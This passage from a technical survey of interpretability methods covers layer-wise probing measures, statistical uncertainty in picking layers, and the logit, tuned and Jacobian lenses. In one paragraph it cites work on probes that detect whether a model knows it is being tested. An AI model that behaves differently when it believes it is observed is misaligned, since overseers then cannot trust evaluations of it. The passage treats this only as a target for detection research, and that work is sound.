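A conditional gain still shows how much information is available at a layer, including whatever earlier layers put there. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that a claim about a pipeline should concern where information is added. A tagger in an old-fashioned language program sits at the stage that produces the tags, however many later stages receive them. They therefore replace layer 0 with the previous layer:

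local conditional gain at ℓ = Acc([h_ℓ; h_ℓ₋₁]) − Acc(h_ℓ₋₁)

A simpler version, Acc(h_ℓ) − Acc(h_ℓ₋₁), is the slope of the ordinary accuracy curve.

Kunz and Kuhlmann trained small MLP probes on 1,000 sentences per language and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They scored words that have their most frequent tag, as when "run" is a verb, separately from words that have a less frequent one, as when "run" is a noun. The probe needs context for the less frequent tags, which they expected to appear in deeper layers.

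For English BERT, the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Highest layer, most frequent tag | Highest layer, other tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 7 |
| Gain conditioned on layer 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Slope of the accuracy curve | 2 | 1 |
| Local conditional gain | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy supports the expected order, conditioning on layer 0 reverses it, and the local conditional gain gives a tie. These measures place the less frequent tags at layer 1, 7 or 8, even though the model and probing task are the same.

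Kunz and Kuhlmann repeated the analysis on six other BERT models, each trained on one language. Each cell below gives the layer for the most frequent tag, then the layer for the other tags.

| Language | Accuracy | Conditioned on layer 0 | Local conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 3, 2 |
| German | 6, 11 | 8, 10 | 4, 1 |
| English | 4, 7 | 10, 8 | 1, 1 |
| Finnish | 3, 4 | 7, 5 | 1, 1 |
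| Hebrew | 3, 5 | 8, 7 | 2, 1 |
| Swedish | 3, 5 | 11, 6 | 2, 1 |
| Turkish | 2, 5 | 3, 11 | 2, 2 |

Accuracy peaks at a later layer for the less frequent tags in all seven languages. After conditioning on layer 0, this holds in only three. By the local measure, the less frequent tags come earlier in four languages and tie in the other three. The models differ in training data and sometimes in training method, so the variation can't be attributed to the languages. The most frequent tags also start at high accuracy and gain little from context, so small differences determine which layer has their highest accuracy.

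Local gains also point to early layers on harder tasks. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to find a word's parent (the word it depends on grammatically) and its grandparent (the parent's parent). They divided each layer's positive gain by the sum of all positive gains. On average, the first three layers contributed 67% of the total for parents and 61% for grandparents. The higher share for parents fits the expected order, but no grouping of layers gave the same order in all seven models.

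Layer 1 dominates because context first reaches a token's vector there. Kunz and Kuhlmann take the size of the jump as a sign that the features behind these scores are shallow. Some of the jump may not require training, since Zhang and Bowman's untrained network also improved at its first layer. Dropping the negative gains also introduces a bias. Noise produces small gains and losses on a flat stretch of the curve, so counting only the gains makes those layers appear to add information when they don't.

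The local gain is a better guide than the peak to where a model computes a concept, but accuracy is enough to show where a probe could read it. The local gain works best if each layer builds on the one before. Kunz and Kuhlmann warn that, because the residual stream can carry information past a layer, a concept could become harder to read and then easier again, and the local gain would then count its return as new.

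### Concept depth

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) extend the idea of a simple-to-complex order beyond grammar. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, they propose that language models acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers. They trained logistic regression probes at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, using nine datasets about facts, emotions and reasoning.

Besides an accuracy threshold of 70%, they use two rules based on the ratio of each layer's accuracy to the previous layer's:

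β_ℓ = a_ℓ / a_ℓ₋₁

The jumping point is the first layer where β is at least 1.1. The converging point is the last layer where β is within 0.03 of 1. Dividing both by the number of layers makes models of different depths comparable.

In the invented curve, β is 1.3 at layer 1, so layer 1 is the jumping point. β first comes within 0.03 of 1 at layer 5, but the formula for the converging point gives the last such layer, which is layer 6. On any curve that ends flat, the formula gives the final layer. Jin and colleagues report converging points in early layers for some datasets, so they presumably used the start of the flat stretch instead.

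The jumping point depends on both where the curve rises and how steeply. An increase from 50% to 55% counts as a jump, while one from 80% to 87% doesn't. A curve that climbs from 50% to 90% by 2 points per layer has no jumping point. Deeper models may spread the same rise over more layers, which makes a jump less likely.

An early converging point is also ambiguous, because a curve can converge by leveling off after a rise or by barely changing at all. Accuracy on the statements about cities started out poor, rose sharply, and leveled off near 100%. Accuracy on CommonClaim, a set of everyday factual claims, changed little across layers, so it converged early.

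Jin and colleagues found that probes reach good accuracy in early or middle layers on datasets classed as easy, but don't reliably pass 70% at any layer on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. However, Jin and colleagues class a dataset as easy partly because probes do well on it in early or middle layers, so the finding that easy concepts appear early is partly true by definition.

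Jin and colleagues also measure difficulty independently, by the average accuracy of three models that answered the questions directly. By this measure, CommonClaim (65%) and a sarcasm dataset (66%) are harder than Counterfact (71%), a set of true and false factual statements. Yet they use the probe results to class CommonClaim and sarcasm as easy and Counterfact as complex. The two measures match at the extremes, such as cities (92%) and a coin-flip puzzle (59%), but not for the datasets in between.

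Still, the curves consistently differ between datasets and look alike across models for the same dataset. Complexity could explain this, but the datasets also differ in length, vocabulary and how well a few words predict the label. A fairer test would vary the complexity within one kind of statement, as Poulis and colleagues did by lengthening lists of cities.

### Waiting for the direction to settle

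All the rules so far use the probe's scores and ignore the direction it finds. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, argues that a good layer is one where that direction has stopped changing. Henry studied 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 models, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs.

The procedure has four steps:

1. At each layer, compute the difference of means for the concept and divide its length by the spread within the two classes. This gives a separation curve.
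2. Cut the curve at the low points between its peaks, so that each peak has its own segment.
3. Take the direction of the difference at the segment's last layer as the settled direction.
4. Use the next layer, which Henry calls the handoff layer, to evaluate it.

The rule sets the handoff layer entirely from the low points of the separation curve and doesn't measure whether the direction has settled. An earlier version described a threshold on how fast the direction turns, but according to the August 2026 revision, the code never used one. The last segment of each pair has no later layer, so the rule gives the model's final layer.

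Henry found that directions change a great deal within segments. The cosine between the first and last directions in a segment averaged 0.285, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Directions estimated from two halves of the same data had a cosine of about 0.97, so sampling noise explains little of the change, although Henry measured that figure at the peak, where the signal is strongest.

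Henry compared layers by removing the concept's direction from the activations at each one and measuring how much of the separation remained at the end of the model. Removal worked better at the handoff layer than at the peak in 341 of the 493 pairs, or 69%. But the handoff layer comes after the peak, and a later removal leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. When Henry compared handoff layers with other layers at matched depths, removal at the handoff layer worked better in only 263 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than chance. The evidence therefore supports removing the concept at a later layer, but not at the handoff layer in particular.

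A concept's direction can change between layers, which is a reason not to reuse a probe from one layer at another. This isn't a problem for an ordinary sweep, which trains a new probe at every layer. But Henry's segments show that a single number can leave out a lot, since 380 of the 493 separation curves had more than one peak.

### Noise in the choice of layer

Even with the rule settled, a finite test set leaves the layer uncertain. If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent items, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

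√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 200 test items and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1/200), or 2.1 percentage points. In the invented curve, layers 4 and 5 differ by only one point, or two items, so the peak could easily be at either layer.

Picking the layer with the highest score tends to overstate that layer's accuracy. Suppose all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 90%, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard error of about 2 points. The highest of 32 normally distributed numbers lies about 2.1 standard errors above their average, so the top layer would score about 94% despite being no better than the others. Errors shared by neighboring layers weaken this effect but don't remove it. Choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data corrects the score, but the choice of layer remains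 uncertain.

A threshold rule, which selects the first layer whose measured accuracy reaches a set level, tends to select a layer that is too early. Suppose the threshold is 90%. A layer whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 23% chance of reaching it on 200 items. With ten such layers in a row and independent errors, the chance that at least one reaches it is above 90%. Requiring accuracy to stay above the threshold for several layers makes this error less likely.

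Comparing layers item by item helps, because every probe in a sweep can be tested on the same items. Suppose layer 12 gets 184 of 200 items right and layer 8 gets 178. If the two scores came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 2.9 points, about as large as the 3-point difference itself. A paired test looks only at the items on which the layers disagree:

- If six items are right only at layer 12 and none only at layer 8, the split is as uneven as it can be. Equally good layers would produce a split this uneven, in either direction, 3% of the time.
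- If 20 items are right only at layer 12 and 14 only at layer 8, equally good layers would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time.

Both cases have the same two accuracies, so they look identical on a plot of the curve. Pairing also reduces the data required. At 90% accuracy, reducing the standard error of a difference to half a percentage point takes about 7,200 items per layer with separate test sets, but about 1,600 shared items if the two layers' predictions differ on 4% of them.

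A researcher can get a range for the onset or the peak, which a test between two layers doesn't directly give, by resampling the test items with replacement, recomputing the whole curve and reapplying the rule that picks the layer, perhaps a thousand times. If the peak falls anywhere from layer 12 to layer 21 in most of the resamples, the researcher should report that range. Each resample has to use the same items at every layer, to preserve the errors that layers share. The resampling should also include probes retrained with new seeds and training examples, since a new seed alone reversed the accuracy ranking of ELMo's layers in Voita and Titov's experiments.

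Such ranges can be wide. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* reports a plateau of good layers in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where linear probes did equally well at layers 19 and 27. Small changes to the data could therefore move the reported peak by eight layers.

The same problem affects claims about safety-relevant features. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the layer where probes best detect whether a model is being tested is late in small Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models but early in larger ones. If accuracy in the larger models plateaus across many layers, the peak could move early even if the feature first becomes readable at the same depth. Onset layers and resampled ranges for each model would help distinguish a real shift in depth from a peak that only moved along a plateau.

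Some researchers avoid naming a single layer. *Where meaning lives* (2026), a study of word properties in ten models with 24 to 64 layers, plots how far each layer falls short of the best one, which makes a plateau visible. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* (Bouwens, 2026) reports only whether a category becomes readable in the early, middle or late layers. Bouwens trained 128 probes on four models to recognize 16 task categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, from 215 prompts, or about 13 per category.

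Bouwens had good reason to be cautious about exact rankings. With 16 categories, the study had an 80% chance of detecting agreement between two models' rankings only if the true correlation was about 0.65 or higher. The rankings also depended on preprocessing. Compared with the default, which standardizes the activations, rank agreement fell to 0.287 with raw activations and to 0.101 when each vector was scaled to the same length. Broad phases hold up better under such changes, although a category near the boundary between two phases can still switch.

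## Reading next-token predictions with the logit lens and the tuned lens

A layer sweep with trained probes can find only the concepts that a researcher has labeled. Another kind of readout applies the model's own unembedding, the matrix that scores every token after the last layer, to the vectors of earlier layers. This ranks the possible next tokens at each layer, so a researcher can find the first layer where the model's final prediction ranks highest. The two most common readouts of this kind, the logit lens and the tuned lens, can differ by several layers on where this happens.

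### Deriving the logit lens

Let u_k be the total that block k adds to the residual stream. In a model with L blocks, the last vector equals the vector at any layer ℓ plus all the later additions. The scores for the next token are therefore

scores = W · Norm(h_ℓ + u_(ℓ+1) + … + u_L)

Here W is the unembedding and Norm is the final normalization. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(h_ℓ)

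The logit lens needs no training, and at the last layer it gives the model's actual output. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the readouts converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a running prediction that each block updates.

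The logit lens can work because each block adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. If a block adds to the stream along the unembedding's direction for "France", that word tends to keep its score unless later blocks write in the opposite direction. But the model applies the unembedding only to the vector that leaves the last block. Earlier vectors only have to work as input to later blocks, which may use different directions from the unembedding.

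### Failures on other models

Belrose and colleagues tested the logit lens on several models released after GPT-2. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 blocks, it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even though the readout kept the model's last block, a change nostalgebraist had proposed for the GPT-Neo family.

On two other open models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token in more than half of the layers was often the one the model had just read. A vector starts out representing the current token, so such a readout shows what remains of the input and gives no information about the prediction.

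Readouts that look sensible can still be biased toward some words. To measure the bias, Belrose and colleagues average the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text, average the model's final probabilities over the same text, and compare the two:

bias = KL(p̄ ‖ q̄) = Σ p̄(v) log₂ [p̄(v) / q̄(v)]

The sum runs over all tokens v, where p̄ is the model's averages and q̄ is the lens's. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens gives about one sixteenth of the correct probability to the tokens that the model typically predicts. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, despite the large difference in size between the two models.

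With a bias this large, a word's probability can rise through the layers for reasons unrelated to the prompt. If a lens gives "the" a probability of 0.1% on average in the middle layers and the model gives it 5% at the end, its probability will tend to rise on any text. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction. A biased series of readouts therefore doesn't show beliefs responding to evidence.

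A constant vector shared by all tokens can also distort what the logit lens shows. In a comment on *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a forum post about the smallest GPT-Neo model, one reader reported that the model's embeddings have an average length of 11.4 and that their mean has a length of 11. Nearly all of each embedding is therefore the same for every token. The logit lens returned the same token for all of these embeddings, while in GPT-2 Small it almost always returned the input token.

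### Adding a bias and a matrix

The tuned lens makes two corrections to the logit lens. The first is to add a constant vector, because the later blocks' additions may not average out to zero. Suppose vectors have two coordinates, and the unembedding scores "Paris" by the first and "Rome" by the second. At some layer the vector is (1, 3) for a prompt about France and (0, 4) for one about Italy, and the later blocks always add (3, 0). The final vectors are (4, 3) and (3, 4), so the model predicts "Paris" and "Rome". The logit lens leaves out the (3, 0) and gives "Rome" both times. Adding b = (3, 0) before the unembedding gives the same predictions as the model.

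The tuned lens also multiplies the vector by a matrix, to correct for representational drift. Drift means that different layers encode the same thing along different directions. If the layer instead stores "Paris" as (0, 1) and "Rome" as (1, 0), the logit lens gets both backwards. No constant can fix this, but a matrix that swaps the two coordinates can. The full formula is

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

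Each layer has its own matrix A_ℓ and bias b_ℓ, which together make up its translator.

Belrose and colleagues measured drift in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of different layers. Two outlier dimensions that first appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. Without them, the covariances grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased. Belrose and colleagues also applied each layer's translator to activations from other layers. The loss rose modestly for nearby layers, and it tended to rise more where the covariances were less alike (rank correlation of −0.78).

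Each translator starts as the identity, so before training it gives the same predictions as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, with the model and its unembedding frozen. In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, each layer's translator has about 0.6 million weights, while a new unembedding would have about 39 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings took longer to train and often made worse predictions.

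A translator can also work on a fine-tuned version of the model it was trained on. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as translators trained on Vicuna itself.

### The final prediction as a target

Training a translator requires no concept labels. If p is the model's final distribution over next tokens and q_ℓ is the lens's distribution at layer ℓ, the loss is the average over many texts of

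KL(p ‖ q_ℓ) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q_ℓ(v)]

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" by giving "Sydney" a probability of 60% and "Canberra" 40%. The tuned lens has its lowest loss when it gives the same probabilities, even though "Sydney" is wrong. A truth probe is trained on labels that mark "The capital of Australia is Sydney" as false, whatever the model predicts.

A probe and a lens can also predict different things at the same token. At the period after "The city of Paris is in France", a truth probe predicts whether the statement is true, while a lens predicts how the next sentence begins. True and false statements may have very similar continuations, so a lens might show no sign of truth at any layer, even in Llama-3.1-8B, where the linear probes of Poulis and colleagues classified city statements almost perfectly from layer 4.

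Belrose and colleagues see training the lens on the model's own output as a safeguard. A probe trained on outside labels can learn things that the model hasn't, but this training doesn't reward the lens for doing so. However, the lens can lower its training loss by reproducing what later layers compute. If a layer encodes "France" and the later blocks turn countries into capitals by a roughly linear step, the matrix A_ℓ can learn that step too. The lens would then give "Paris" at a layer that encodes only "France". A translator can't multiply two features together, so it can reproduce only the simpler steps.

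*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length overview, treats the tuned lens as evidence that factual information often emerges much earlier than the logit lens suggests. But an early readout could also mean that the layer contains only clues from which a linear map can predict the answer. Comparisons with the Jacobian lens favor this explanation in some cases, because the tuned lens often gives the final answer at layers where the Jacobian lens finds an intermediate step.

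### Two curves for GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) ran both lenses on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, over 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The table shows how often the top-ranked token was the actual next token. Balogh numbers the blocks from 0, so L2 in the paper is layer 3 in the table.

| Layer | Logit lens (%) | Tuned lens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.7 | 3.5 |
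| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 16.2 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 24.6 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 | 34.4 | 37.3 |
| 12 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The tuned lens first reaches 10% accuracy at layer 3 (Balogh's L2), and the logit lens at layer 7 (L6). Both end at 39.0%, the model's own accuracy. The four-layer gap depends on the threshold, and different rules for summarizing the accuracy curves give different gaps.

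| Rule | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer to reach 10% | 7 | 3 |
| First layer to reach 20% | 9 | 8 |
| First layer to reach 30% | 11 | 10 |
| Largest gain over the previous layer | 10 | 8 |
| Expected layer | 8.4 | 7.0 |

The tuned lens leads the logit lens by 5 to 8 points at most layers. From layer 1 to layer 5, both curves gain less than a point per layer on average, so a lead of that size shifts the layer where a curve crosses a threshold by several layers. From layer 7 to layer 10, they gain about 5 or 6 points per layer, so the same lead shifts the crossing by only about one layer. Balogh finds slow gains at first and faster ones in the later middle layers with both lenses, so this pattern is better supported than any single onset layer.

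Defining onset as the first layer where the correct token ranks first also counts cases where the model's final prediction is wrong. With the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer in 47% of cases, but at the last layer in only 39%. In about 8% of cases, then, an earlier layer gave the right token but the last layer did not, and some of these early successes may be luck.

### A circuit that appears six layers earlier

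*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a case where the tuned lens changed the account of how a model reaches an answer. Oskin trained a 12-block model whose internal units are designed to be interpretable. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model predicts "worst". Oskin decoded what each attention and feed-forward sublayer adds to the residual stream, rather than the accumulated vector.

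Words related to the answer appeared only in layers 10 to 12 with the logit lens, but from layer 4 with the tuned lens, where the feed-forward output included "worst". At layer 6, the feed-forward output decoded to "opposite" and the attention output to "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", words that often follow a superlative. Oskin concludes that the middle layers determine that the next word should be the opposite of a superlative, and the last layers select the word.

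Every logit-lens readout comes from the final token, but some tuned-lens readouts come from whichever earlier token gave the most relevant words, so the two lenses are not always compared at the same position. The tuned lens's superlative words, for example, come from the position of "of". The readouts for "worst" and "opposite" come from the final token with both lenses. But the display has five words for each of 24 sublayers, and at layer 4 "worst" is listed after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". Someone who knows the answer can easily find a few related words among 120. The early onset would be more convincing if it held across many prompts, with the relevant words chosen in advance.

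Oskin's wider survey of the same model suggests that drift explains some of what the logit lens misses. With the logit lens, 38.7% of feed-forward units decoded to a recognizable category of words. Counting units that decoded with either lens raised the share to 65.3% overall, and from 15% to 73% in one middle layer. Some of that increase occurred because each unit had two chances to decode. About 35% of the units remained unreadable with both lenses, so a unit can respond to something specific without producing words that name it.

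### Frequent words in early layers

Researchers disagree about what the tuned lens shows in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied it to four open models as they predicted the next token of Wikipedia passages. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. By the last layer, almost 80% of those early predictions had changed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers have little information about the context, so their predictions follow word frequency, and that later layers refine those predictions.

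In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) instead traced the tuned lens's advantage in the early layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to its bias b alone. In layers 0 to 33, about the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity. Removing the bias made its readouts almost the same as the logit lens's, which are mostly noise at those depths. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers.

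*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes a similar ambiguity in a chess-playing network, where bias terms may align the coordinates of different layers or may encode learned expectations about the game.

A constant vector can easily produce frequent words. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, showed that a single direction d in the unembedding approximately encodes how often each token occurs:

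softmax(W d) ≈ word frequencies in the training text

Fitting the unembedding's weights to word counts, without running the model, revealed a direction d associated with word frequency in every model family examined, including Pythia and Llama. A bias along d makes the lens favor common words on every prompt.

Gupta and colleagues considered whether the lens itself could be responsible and ran several checks. In one, the tuned lens's average probability for each token closely matched the model's final average, so the lens was not giving frequent words too much probability overall. But a lens that ignored its input would pass this check as well. If q is the same for every prompt, its average loss is

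average KL(p ‖ q) = average KL(p ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero only when q equals p̄. The best constant readout is therefore the model's average prediction. For the same reason, the tuned lens's low bias in Belrose and colleagues' tests doesn't by itself show that the lens extracts anything from a layer.

Gupta and colleagues also argue that a flaw in the training loss would make frequent words dominate at every layer, whereas these words dominate only in early layers. This rules out a flaw that acts equally at all depths, but not a lens that relies on its bias term only where the activations contain little information about the next token.

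Their most direct check was to reduce the weight of "the" in the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" remained the second most common top guess in the early layers. This is evidence against the idea that the lens learned to favor "the" only because "the" dominated its training. But other frequent words kept their full weight, and a bias that raises them along direction d would tend to raise "the" too.

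Other results suggest that the lens does use some of the input in these models. If its readout were constant, the top token would be the same for every prompt, but in Pythia-6.9B almost a quarter of the first-layer guesses were outside the ten most frequent tokens. Stronger evidence comes from Balogh's figures for GPT-2 Small, where the tuned lens was right 3.5% of the time at layer 0 and 9.0% after one block. A lens that always predicted "the" would be right about 4% to 5% of the time, based on the word frequency Gupta and colleagues report, so the tuned lens did no better than that at layer 0 but did better after one block.

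The conclusion about Sonnet 4.5 also depends on how long b is relative to the activations h. Even when A is the identity, the lens unembeds h + b, which still includes h. If b is ten times as long as h, the sum always points within about 6 degrees of b, and the readout hardly changes from prompt to prompt. If they are equally long, the readout can change a lot. Removing b identifies the source of the lens's advantage but doesn't measure how much the readout varies with the input.

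The dispute affects claims about the layer at which a prediction first appears. Gupta and colleagues report that when the final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first becomes the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives get there closer to layer 20. A readout that always gives "the" would be correct from the first layer whenever the model's final prediction is "the", so the bias may explain some of the early onset for determiners.

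A constant can't explain findings about rarer words. When Pythia-6.9B recalled three-token answers, the first token became the top prediction at around layer 27, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12.

### Separating the two explanations

Gupta and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues studied different models, so both could be right about their own. To find out, a researcher could compare the tuned lens with a readout that never receives the activations:

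1. Average the model's final distributions over the training text to get p̄, the best constant readout.
2. Train a tuned lens at every layer on the same text.
3. On new text, calculate how much the lens improves on the constant: gain = average KL(p ‖ p̄) − average KL(p ‖ q_ℓ).
4. Repeat the third step after giving the lens activations from randomly chosen other prompts.

The gain is the layer's usable information about the model's output, meaning the information that a translator can extract from the layer's activations. A gain near zero would mean that the lens extracts no information about the prompt at that layer, even if the words it produces look sensible. If the gain is clearly positive and disappears when the activations come from the wrong prompts, the readout depends on something the layer encodes about the text.

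A positive gain could still coexist with a preference for frequent words that comes from the bias. The part of the readout that points along d splits into two terms:

d · (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) = d · A_ℓ h_ℓ + d · b_ℓ

Most of the preference for frequent words should come from the term that contains h_ℓ if the early layers themselves favor those words, as Gupta and colleagues argue, or from b_ℓ if the lens adds the preference. But part of h_ℓ may be the same for every prompt, like the offset in GPT-Neo's embeddings, and that part carries no information about the prompt. A researcher should therefore check how much the term containing h_ℓ varies between prompts.

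Liu and colleagues measured this kind of variation in models' final vectors. The component along d shrank as a passage supplied more context, and it jumped when they switched to a different article partway through. It stayed high when they shuffled the words. Repeating the experiment at each layer would show where the preference for frequent words begins to respond to context.

A simpler control is enough for claims about a particular word. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes a test on a language model with an attached image adapter, using six pictures of dogs and six of cats. The score is how often "dog" outranks "cat" on the parts of an image that show a dog, minus how often it does on parts that show a cat. A lens that always ranks "dog" above "cat" scores zero. With the logit lens, "dog" outranked "cat" even on the cats until about layer 45, and the score was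 weak and unstable until about layer 50. Testing only the dog pictures could have placed the onset of "dog" far too early.

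## Reading unspoken intermediate concepts with the Jacobian lens

A model sometimes works out a concept that appears in neither its input nor its output. To complete "The color of the planet named after the Roman god of war is", it may first identify the planet as Mars and then recall that Mars is red. A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, "red", not to show intermediate concepts such as "Mars". A probe could detect "Mars", but only if it were trained on labeled examples. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which can show such concepts without labels.

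### Averaging the effect of a vector

Where the logit lens ignores the later blocks, the J-lens replaces them with their average first-order effect. Write h_(ℓ,t) for the vector at layer ℓ and token position t. A small change to this vector changes the final vector at position t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian ∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(ℓ,t) is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over all positions t and over all positions t′ from t onward:

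J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = W · Norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

W and Norm are again the model's unembedding and final normalization. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens. A high score for "Mars" means that, on average over many texts, adding a little of this vector to the residual stream would make the model more likely to output "Mars" at that position or a later one. The score can be high even if the model is not about to output "Mars" in the current text.

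A small example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose a layer has a feature m, which is 1 when the text concerns Mars, and a feature s, which is 1 when a color word should come next. Both are otherwise 0. The later blocks turn them into two final scores:

Mars = m, red = 3ms

When both features are 1, "red" scores 3 and "Mars" scores 1. The derivative of the "red" score is 3s with respect to m and 3m with respect to s. Both equal 3 on this prompt, so a Jacobian computed from this prompt alone would score "red" at 3 + 3 = 6 and "Mars" at 1. Suppose that in ordinary text s is 1 at only 1% of positions and m at 0.1%. The average derivatives are then 0.03 and 0.003, and the J-lens scores "red" at 0.033 and "Mars" at 1. Averaging keeps the effect of m on the "Mars" score, which is the same in every text, but almost removes the step from Mars to red, which happens only when a color is needed.

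A tuned lens at the same layer would learn that color words tend to follow when s is 1, so it would raise the score of "red" even if s had no effect on those words.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stopped the J-lens at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes made the readouts noisier. They also tried taking the median instead of the mean, holding attention patterns fixed, and counting only the current position or only later ones. Results were similar across these versions, and ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses. However, the comparison pooled scores over layers, so the layer where a concept first appears could still differ between versions.

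### Three lenses on the same prompt

Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, renumbered from 0 to 100. Their "layer 58" is 58% of the way through Sonnet 4.5, not its 58th block. Neighboring sampled layers are about 4 percentage points apart, so an onset reported at 38% could lie anywhere between 33% and 38%. In a 32-block model such as Llama-3.1-8B, 38% would be about layer 12.

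The table compares the three lenses on a two-step prompt whose answer, "red", depends on first identifying Mars. For each lens, it shows the top-ranked words and what the onset of a word means.

| Lens | Top-ranked words by depth | What the onset marks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onward | A linear map can guess the answer |
| J-lens | "color" in the layers soon after 38%, then "Mars", then "red" | The vector disposes the model to say the word |
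| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58%, then "Mars" and "red" | The word lies along the output layer's own direction for it |

"Red" first appears at a much earlier layer with the tuned lens than with the J-lens or the logit lens, although all three read the same activations. "Mars" never ranks first with the tuned lens, though it appears lower in the ranking at some layers. The J-lens and the logit lens show "Mars" in much the same upper layers, so on this prompt the J-lens mainly adds "color" at earlier layers.

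Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of word will come next, then gives the most likely word of that kind. A planet with a less common color would test this explanation. If it is right, the tuned lens should first give a common color such as "red" and switch to the correct one in later layers.

The other examples follow a similar pattern. When a prompt in Chinese asked for the opposite of "small", both the J-lens and the logit lens showed "opposite" and then "big" before the Chinese answer. The J-lens also showed "Chinese", one sampled layer earlier. When the model had to evaluate 3² − 2 without writing it out while copying an unrelated sentence, both lenses showed "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" before them. The logit lens gave mostly noise on a protein sequence and a face drawn in text characters,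 while the tuned lens predicted the next letter of the sequence or a blank space.

### Results on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues picked those prompts to illustrate how the lenses differ. For a fairer comparison, they assembled six larger sets covering two-step facts, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is a single token and appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. They chose one token position per prompt and applied every lens there.

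Their measure, pass@k, is the share of intermediate concepts that rank among the top k words in at least one layer. If "Mars" ranks third at its best layer, it counts for pass@5 but not for pass@1. They summarized pass@k over many values of k in a single score, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the intermediate concept first.

The J-lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations but larger for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the chosen position is a period or a line break, where the next token is a poor guide to what the model has computed.

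Pass@k counts a hit at any layer, so it measures whether a lens finds the concept, not how early. Pooling over layers also makes hits easier. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues had the model read lists of unrelated words and counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top 25 tokens at each comma. The count was about six when a hit at any layer from 38% to 92% of the model's depth was enough, but only one or two at a single layer. Comparing onsets would require calculating pass@k separately at each layer and finding where each lens first reaches the same threshold.

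The ranking reverses when the lenses are used to predict the next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The J-lens is worst, trailing even the logit lens through most of the model. A lens that predicts the output poorly can therefore still be good at revealing the intermediate steps that lead to it.

### Changing the intermediate concept

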